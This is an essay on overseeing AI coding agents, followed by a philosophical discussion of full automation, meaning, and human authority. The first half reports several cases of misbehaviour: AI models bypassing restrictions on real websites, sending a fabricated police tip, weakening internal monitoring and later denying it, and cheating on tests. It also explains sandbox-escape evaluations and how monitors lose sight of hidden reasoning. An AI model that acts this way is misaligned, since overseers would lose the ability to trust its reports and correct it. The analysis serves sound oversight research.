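Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI examined how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supervise their internal coding agents, using what the companies had published. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), OpenAI had an AI model review about 99.9 per cent of its agents' activity, but the review came about 30 minutes later, so a warning could arrive after the company had accepted the code. At Anthropic, people reviewed roughly 30 summaries a week. Each agent also sent its reviewer an explanation of what it had done, and reviewers tend to accept such explanations. The researchers could not find a named person or team at any of the companies with the power to pause a model. Someone may well have that power, but outsiders cannot check.

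These AI reviewers often rely on the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explained why this text might remain useful. A language model can do only a limited number of computing steps in sequence before it produces the next word. To reason for longer, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people use paper for long division. Highly dangerous plans would probably need long reasoning, so a monitor would have a chance to read them.

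A little over a year later, models could do much more without writing out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a summary by the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. The 2025 argument may still hold for the longest chains of reasoning, but models can now do quite a lot of reasoning that nobody can read.

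Newer models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. In another test, researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

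The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and the researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

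Some of the trend results from developers' choices. According to Inc. Russia, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra attributed it to design, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to growing ability. A smaller model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a larger one that writes little, and can sometimes match its performance, but it costs more to run. A model that can hide a plan does not necessarily have one, and the study found that in some tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

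Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the AI being monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The competitive pressure that leads firms to drop human reviewers could also lead them to economise on AI reviewers.

### What happened in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested oversight outside simulations. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some US government sites (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). In most cases a model could not finish its task as instructed and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

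While practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked it as spam. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model sent the tip on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The company had a transcript of what the model did, but nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. The tip was harmless, so the delay did little damage, but the police called it "unacceptable".

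Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts while investigating models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One person reading a transcript a minute, full time, would need about 4,000 years to finish, so people can read only the few that software selects.

Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every known case in tests. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tools would stop kinds of behaviour nobody has found yet.

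After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and set stricter rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described one of them in August. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, they should pause the activity. On 20 September, an agent in training got limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). But an automatic switch failed to go off, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*), five times as long as the August rule seems to allow.

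OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published a week after the incident, says the company is still working towards safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's fuller account in November, says the company cannot yet rely on models' alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

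The company has also built a central system that can stop any model at work in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. This is an improvement because people no longer have to rely on each research program having its own working off-switch. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide, so the faster switch makes little difference if they spend two hours working out whether an alert is serious.

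An off switch also depends on people being alerted to a problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding work in early October. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe and had no satisfying explanation for them.

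In all these cases people eventually found out about the behaviour and stopped it, so oversight of today's models has some real effect. But they often did so late, and a more capable agent could do more in two and a half hours than these agents, which were not much more capable than the staff supervising them.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The main hope for overseeing more capable systems is that people can check work they could not have done. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number may take years, but anybody with a computer can confirm the answer instantly. If most important work were like this, people could supervise machines far cleverer than themselves. But there is no such quick test for a company's strategy or a plan for training a safe AI.

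AI may help people oversee systems more capable than themselves. A person who cannot review a program of 100,000 lines could ask one AI to write it and another to look for flaws. If the second AI pointed to a line and explained what was wrong with it, she might be able to judge that claim herself. In a related method called debate, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Its supporters hope that a false argument is harder to defend than to expose, so that the judge can pick the winner without being an expert.

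People may have little choice but to use AI to help oversee AI. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned the British prime minister in a letter of 30 November that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems.

Even a good AI monitor leaves people with a lot to check. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand will raise about 1,010 alerts, and all but nine or ten will be false alarms. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take ten or eleven people a full working day. Those people would be in the position Bainbridge described, looking for a rare failure among hundreds of false alarms. Setting a higher threshold for alerts would reduce their work, but the monitor would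 miss more harmful actions.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which a weaker overseer tried to keep a stronger opponent honest. They rated the players on the scale used in chess, where a player 400 points weaker can expect to score about 9 per cent. They then used the results to model a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. They estimated that, across a gap of 400 points, the best such chain would succeed 52 per cent of the time in debate but only 10 per cent of the time at finding flaws that the stronger model had hidden in computer code. The rates fell further with stronger systems.

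These results come from short games with a clear winner, in which the stronger model was always trying to deceive. If real models are mostly honest, oversight will work better than this. Real overseers can also limit what a model may do, run it again or ask a third model. But a superintelligence might be ahead of people by much more than 400 points. The difference between the debate and code results also suggests that success depends heavily on the task, so a method that works for reviewing medical advice may fail for reviewing software.

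The helpers also have to be honest. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and that all five sometimes cheated. When researchers asked them about it, the models both admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that the behaviour depends on how developers train a model. Developers can change that training, but AISI considers cheating especially dangerous in work where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research, which developers hope to use AI to do.

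### Governing experts without following every step

People already oversee experts whose work they could not do. A judge who has never studied medicine decides whether a surgeon was negligent. Shareholders employ managers who know far more about the business than they do, and citizens vote governments out without having read the budget. These overseers set goals or rules, look at the results and decide whom to trust. If that is enough to oversee AI, people could keep final authority over it.

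But in each case, the people in charge get a lot of help. The judge hears another surgeon testify for the other side, and both surgeons could lose their reputations, or even go to prison, for lying. Shareholders have auditors, and voters have newspapers and an opposition party that wants to expose the government's mistakes. These arrangements work because experts with similar ability and different interests are willing to contradict each other.

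Oversight still fails sometimes. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it, and shareholders lost nearly everything when Enron collapsed in 2001. The auditors were as clever as the managers they were checking, but they lacked independence.

AI systems might lack it too, since similar models tend to miss the same errors. A model also has no career to lose, and it is unclear whether it cares about anything that a court could take away. Results may also come too late to be useful. Voters can judge a government after four years because its successor can usually repair the damage, but an AI that controlled weapons or trained its own successor could do irreversible harm before anyone saw the results.

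In 2021 the writer Ajeya Cotra compared people overseeing more capable AI to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, some will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, and some want the company for themselves. The child can interview them and give them trial tasks, but all three kinds of candidate can work out what she hopes to see, so she has no good way to use her legal right to choose.

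Today's models already seem to recognise many of their tests. In 96 per cent of the runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to ifeng. Evaluators learn less about how a model behaves outside tests if it can tell when it is being tested.

But if the candidates are machines, the child has some advantages that Cotra's story leaves out. She can put the same candidate through a thousand trials, erase its memory after each one and compare the answers. She can read at least some of its reasoning. Developers can also look inside a model while it works, as OpenAI's monitors already do. A judge can't do any of this with an expert witness. How useful these advantages are depends on whether the models' reasoning stays readable and whether researchers learn to interpret what happens inside the models.

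Professions such as medicine and accountancy developed their checks over generations, while the abilities of doctors and accountants changed slowly. AI agents now improve greatly within a year. An oversight method that works on one model may fail on the next, so people would have to retest it before giving each new model more power.

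## Whether a world that does not need people would be good for them

In his October 2026 essay, Klein asks what could still be wrong if oversight works, the machines are safe and everybody shares the wealth they produce. He imagines offering Americans a bargain. If they press a red button, China becomes so dominant that Americans can barely follow what is happening at the frontier of science and industry. In return, they become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and wonderful entertainment, and may no longer need to work. But they can never take back the control they gave up. Klein thinks people who build AI are hoping for a more extreme version of this future, with AI in China's place.

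In a world that does not need people, they could lose their lead in science and industry, their jobs, and their final authority, but these losses need not come together. Denmark does not lead the world in science or industry, yet it regularly comes near the top of international rankings of life satisfaction. Danes still have jobs, however, and can vote their government out. People could also get some of the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, while keeping their jobs and final authority.

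Klein's main example of losing the lead is mathematics. OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once, with solutions to nearly 400 difficult problems. Two of the problems had been central to his father's research on how electrons move through disordered crystals, and nobody had known how to begin solving them. His father wrote that he was glad, for the first time, to be retired. The new Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians had not wanted this work done.

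Klein admits that he never understood his father's mathematics, but he could have asked his father about it. If no human understood the next discoveries, one loss would be that people could ask only the machine what they mean and would have to trust its answer. Fakti's *Artificial Intelligence Could Make Us Richer*, a summary of the essay, reports that Klein reaches no clear verdict on the bargain.

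### The case for a world without work

The hope that machines will free people from work is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times richer within a century. He expected that subsistence would then no longer be humanity's main problem, and that people could stop treating greed as a virtue and learn to enjoy life for its own sake.

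Keynes was right about growth, as incomes in Britain and the United States have risen more than fourfold. But he expected far more leisure than people have taken. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25 per cent less than when Keynes was writing. That would reduce a 48-hour week to 36 hours, while Keynes had imagined 15. Bostrom thinks people chose to consume more instead, partly to outdo one another. Two billionaires cannot both own the world's largest yacht, however rich they become. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames the well-off for taking most of the gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling.

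Full automation would end the competition to earn more by working, because people could not find jobs. But it would not by itself ensure that everyone got a share of the gains.

The best argument for such a world may be how much suffering it could end. Malaria alone kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children. Bostrom thinks getting rid of the worst things in human and animal life might be reason enough to want a utopia.

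John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway, goes further and argues that paid work is itself bad for most people. *Automation and Utopia is now available* sets out the main claims of his 2019 book, including that people should hasten the end of human work. By work he means anything people do for pay or in the hope of future pay. In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, he accepts that many people like their jobs but says employment is still structurally bad and technology is making it worse. His complaints in the book include employers' power over staff, insecure contracts and how much of people's lives work takes up.

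Some evidence for his view comes from how people feel during the day. Bryson and MacKerron (2017) used a smartphone app to ask tens of thousands of people in Britain what they were doing and how happy they were. Of 40 activities, only being ill in bed ranked below paid work for happiness.

Automation does not always relieve people of drudgery, though. In an interview for Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow discusses "reverse centaurs", people who serve a machine instead of being helped by it, such as drivers who take orders from an app. Workers could spend decades working this way before full automation arrived. This is a good reason to regulate how companies use AI, but it also supports Danaher's claim that many jobs are not worth defending.

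### Losing a job and losing the point of effort

Danaher is much more worried about automating the rest of life. People find meaning partly in making a difference to the world, and he thinks a machine that acts for them cuts the link between what they do and what happens. His example is the film *WALL-E*, in which robots run a spaceship while its overweight passengers float in chairs, eating and watching screens.

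In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias still had scarcity and sickness but handled them better. Bostrom asks what people would have left to do once they had solved these problems altogether.

Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. If a robot takes a gardener's job, her redundancy is shallow because she can still grow vegetables for her family, get exercise and study botany. Under deep redundancy, a machine grows better vegetables for free, tiny robots keep her fit while she sleeps, and another machine puts the botany straight into her brain. Full automation, which concerns only paid work, would bring shallow redundancy but not necessarily deep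 redundancy.

Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is fairly easy to deal with. Schools could prepare children for conversation, art, sport and nature as well as for employment. Deep redundancy is harder because practical needs have always given human lives their shape. He compares these needs to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together.

He still thinks much of value would survive. People could feel pleasure, perhaps far more intensely than now, and combine it with an appreciation of beauty or truth. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole, but she has chosen the goal of getting it there with a club. Similarly, a person in utopia could decide to build a table without a machine's help.

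Other people could supply purposes that are less arbitrary. If a man wants his friend to write a speech for his wedding, a better speech from an AI would not give him what he wants. A community may feel that it has kept up a tradition only if its own members perform the rituals. Bostrom suspects that many such reasons for acting are hard to notice today because people are busy with more urgent problems.

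Whether this is enough depends partly on what makes a life meaningful. Hammerton contrasts Bostrom's view with that of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who holds that a meaningful life must produce something of value. A person whose every effort is redundant could not do that. Bostrom replies that she could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than people have now. Hammerton finds this plausible but points out that Bostrom does not systematically defend his theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning.

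Purposes that come from other people are the most convincing, but they last only while people care who does something for them. If the friend came to prefer an AI's company, the woman would have no speech to write. Bostrom expects AI companions to become very appealing and is reluctant to assume that preferring them would be a mistake.

### Whether people need work

Even Keynes, who predicted the end of the struggle for subsistence, dreaded the change. He thought evolution had shaped people for that struggle, so its end might cause a general "nervous breakdown". He believed that most of the idle rich of his day, who had money but no duties or ties, had failed badly at living well. He proposed a 15-hour week because people would need the work, though it is often remembered as a forecast of how much work the economy would need. He thought three hours a day would satisfy most people.

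Research on unemployment suggests that his fear was reasonable. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) used surveys that followed the same Germans for several years and found that losing a job reduced life satisfaction by far more than the loss of income could explain. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had much more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day.

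But some of this harm comes from being out of work in a society that expects people to have jobs. Clark (2003) found that unemployment hurt people in Britain less when more of those around them were also unemployed. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired, although little changed for them except that they were no longer expected to have a job.

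This may also explain why people can dislike working yet suffer when they lose their jobs. Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs but enjoyed their days about as much. If unemployment mainly harms how people judge their lives, a society that no longer judged them by their jobs might remove much of that harm.

The evidence on retirement looks more encouraging than the evidence on unemployment. Bonsang and Klein (2012) found that Germans who retired voluntarily were on average about as satisfied with their lives as before, while those who had to retire became less satisfied. But retirees can look back on a career and usually feel that they have earned their rest. A 20-year-old who had never had the chance to work might feel differently.

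Money seems to do lottery winners good. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives five to 22 years later than comparable players. Most winners keep working, though. Cesarini and colleagues (2017) found that Swedes who won $100,000 earned only about $1,100 a year less afterward. Those who do stop still live in a society that needs workers, so they can return to work if they get bored.

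None of these groups has lived in a rich society where hardly anybody worked. Marienthal comes closest to a community without jobs, but its people were poor and wanted the factory to reopen. The evidence suggests that people may not need much work. Kamerāde and colleagues (2019) found that people in Britain got the mental health benefits of paid work from about eight hours a week, and that longer hours added little. But those people were doing jobs that somebody needed done, and it is unclear whether eight hours of work that a machine could do better would help as much.

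The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* also objects that a government cheque can replace a person's pay but not the identity that came with the job. It proposes that workers own part of the capital that replaces them. Ownership would give them income and some influence, but a former paralegal with shares in a legal AI company might not feel part of the legal profession.

### Work and dignity

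Religious thinkers have their own reasons for valuing work. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about "safeguarding the human person" in the time of AI. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, which defended fair wages and workers' associations during the Industrial Revolution. According to Salon, the pope warned that AI threatens people with "new forms of slavery". Liz Shuler is the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. She told O’Connell (2026), in *AFL-CIO president*, that the union movement could have written the encyclical.

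The Catholic tradition that began with *Rerum Novarum* treats work as more than a source of income. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II distinguished what work produces from what it does for the person doing it. He held that work has dignity mainly because a person does it, so a street sweeper's work matters, as a surgeon's does. By this reasoning, if a machine took over the sweeping and did it better, the sweeper would still lose what the work did for him.

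This is a good argument that a generous income would not be enough. It is a weaker argument for keeping paid employment, because a monk who tends a garden and a father who looks after his children are also working. A fully automated society could honour and support such work. Deep redundancy would be a greater threat, since the children might no longer need their father's care. Even then, he would keep his dignity according to Catholic teaching, which holds that people have dignity whether or not they can work.

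### Whether chosen challenges are enough

People also want to achieve things and to be in touch with the real world. The philosopher Robert Nozick tried to show this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining an experience machine. A person could float in a tank while electrodes gave her the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. She would choose her experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse because they want to write the novel as well as feel that they have, and because they want to be a certain kind of person, which somebody floating in a tank is not.

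Part of this reluctance may come from a preference for the life people already have. De Brigard (2010) told students to imagine that they were in such a machine and asked whether they would leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay. Many people, then, care about reality, but not always more than everything else.

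A world run by AI need not deceive anyone, so it is closer to Nozick's "result machine" than to his more famous experience machine. The result machine produces in the real world whatever result its user would have produced. If a doctor used it to cure her patients, they really would recover, but Nozick thought something would still be wrong, because the machine would be living her life for her. Danaher has the same worry about automation.

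Danaher considers two solutions. People could merge with machines so that their actions still mattered, but he doubts that this would be practical or attractive. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to worlds and challenges they create themselves. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he expects this to preserve people's agency, give them many utopias to choose from and keep them meaningfully connected to the real world.

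A virtual utopia differs from the experience machine because its inhabitants know what they are doing and really do it. A woman who wins a chess tournament has beaten real opponents, even though she only moved pieces of wood and a computer could have beaten them all. Some mountaineers already refuse help that would make a climb easier. In 1978, Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without bottled oxygen, and the climb was still an achievement even though they could have used it.

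Chosen challenges can provide real achievement, but they cannot replace every kind. A doctor who enjoys difficult diagnoses could practise on invented cases. But if she values saving patients' lives, invented cases cannot give her that, and she could make herself needed only by denying somebody better treatment. Mathematicians would lose part of what they value. They could look for their own proofs without reading the machine's, and understanding a theorem would be as satisfying as before, but they could no longer be the first to know something. The people whose work matters most to others would probably lose the most, while many cashiers and call-centre staff might gladly exchange their jobs for challenges they chose.

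### Freedom under a kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives perhaps the clearest account of what people could lose even if their lives were meaningful and full of achievement. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her life at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kind master may spend every day as he pleases, but only because his master allows it. He has to keep the master happy, and he has no remedy if the master changes.

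In later work, Pettit used the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald indulges her in almost everything, but the law and customs of the time would let him forbid any of it. Pettit thinks Nora is not free, although she would be almost completely free if freedom meant only that nobody was interfering. In his view, freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has uncontrolled power over her choices. People who lived happily under an AI with final authority would be in much the same position as Nora.

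A supporter of a handover could reply that a perfectly aligned AI differs from Torvald because it could not change its mind about serving people's interests. Pettit's earlier definition leaves some room for this reply. In 1997, he counted interference as arbitrary when nothing forced the person interfering to consider the interests and opinions of those affected, and an AI's design might force it to consider them. The reply is harder to defend against his later work, where he asks whether the people affected control the interference. In one example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only at 24 hours' notice. She can refuse him a drink tonight without dominating him, because she is following his instructions and he can change them tomorrow. A handover that people could cancel would resemble this arrangement, but in Klein's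 bargain they could never take back control.

A more practical reply is that people already depend on systems they do not control. A city would run short of food within days if deliveries stopped, and few of its residents could repair the electricity grid, yet they do not feel enslaved by it. Pettit himself holds that only agents can dominate people, so a market or a power station cannot dominate anyone, though its owner might.

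This is a good reply if AI is like the grid, as Farrell and Shalizi's comparison of AI with markets and bureaucracies might suggest. But an AI that governed would make decisions, listen to requests and refuse some, so it would be much more like Torvald. People also have some control over the systems they depend on now. They can sue an electricity company, and a parliament can change the law that makes a central bank independent. Dependence is normal, but it becomes domination when an agent has power over people who cannot challenge or replace it.

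Such an agent could also be human. The historian Jill Lepore, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (Hedges), is more worried about the people who control AI than about AI itself, and she objects to companies running it without public oversight. Even if people formally kept final authority, full automation could leave most of them dependent on a few owners or officials for their income. It could also make them freer, since employees who need their wages often have to put up with a bad boss, which is one of Danaher's complaints about work. Much would depend on whether people had an enforceable legal right to their income, and Ball and Kulveit give reasons to fear that automation would weaken such rights.

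### Which future each objection applies to

Someone could object to a world without jobs but not to rule by AI, or the other way round. The table compares a fully automated society where people still hold final authority with one where AI holds final authority but people still have jobs.

| Objection | Full automation, people hold final authority | People have jobs, AI holds final authority |
|---|---|---|
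| People lose the routine, status and identity that jobs provide | Applies, though customs might change | Does not apply |
| Human effort no longer makes a practical difference | Applies to paid work, and to everything under deep redundancy | Applies mainly to politics |
| Games replace achievements that other people needed | Applies in many fields | Applies mainly to political achievements |
| People depend on a power they cannot challenge or remove | Applies if owners or officials escape public control | Applies even if the AI is kind |
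| People cannot reverse the change if they regret it | Does not apply in principle | Applies unless the AI agrees to step aside |

The objections about meaning and achievement are mostly about full automation, while Pettit's applies most directly to a loss of final authority. The losses from automation would also be easier to repair. A society that found leisure unbearable could reserve some jobs for people or share the remaining work in 15-hour weeks, as long as people still had the power to pass such laws. If they had given up final authority, they would have to ask the AI for any change. So even people who agree with Danaher about work have a reason to be cautious about handing over that authority.

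### What the public wants

Few people seem to expect the good version of this future. In a recent Pew Research Center poll cited by Salon, 16 per cent of Americans predicted that AI would be positive for society, 40 per cent expected it to be negative, 31 per cent expected equal amounts of good and bad, and 13 per cent were unsure. These predictions do not show what people would choose if they believed the machines would be safe and everybody would be rich.

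People's preferences are clearer when they are asked about particular uses of AI. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), Pew found that most Americans were willing to let AI help forecast the weather and develop new medicines, but most wanted it to play no part in advising people about their faith in God or judging whether two people could fall in love. Whether people welcome AI seems to depend on whether they care mainly about the result or about who is involved, which is roughly the distinction Bostrom relies on.

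Workers make a similar distinction within their own jobs. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao et al., 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about which of their tasks they would like AI to do. They favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks, most often to free time for more valuable work. In 45 per cent of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. But these workers still had other work to move on to, which full automation would take away.
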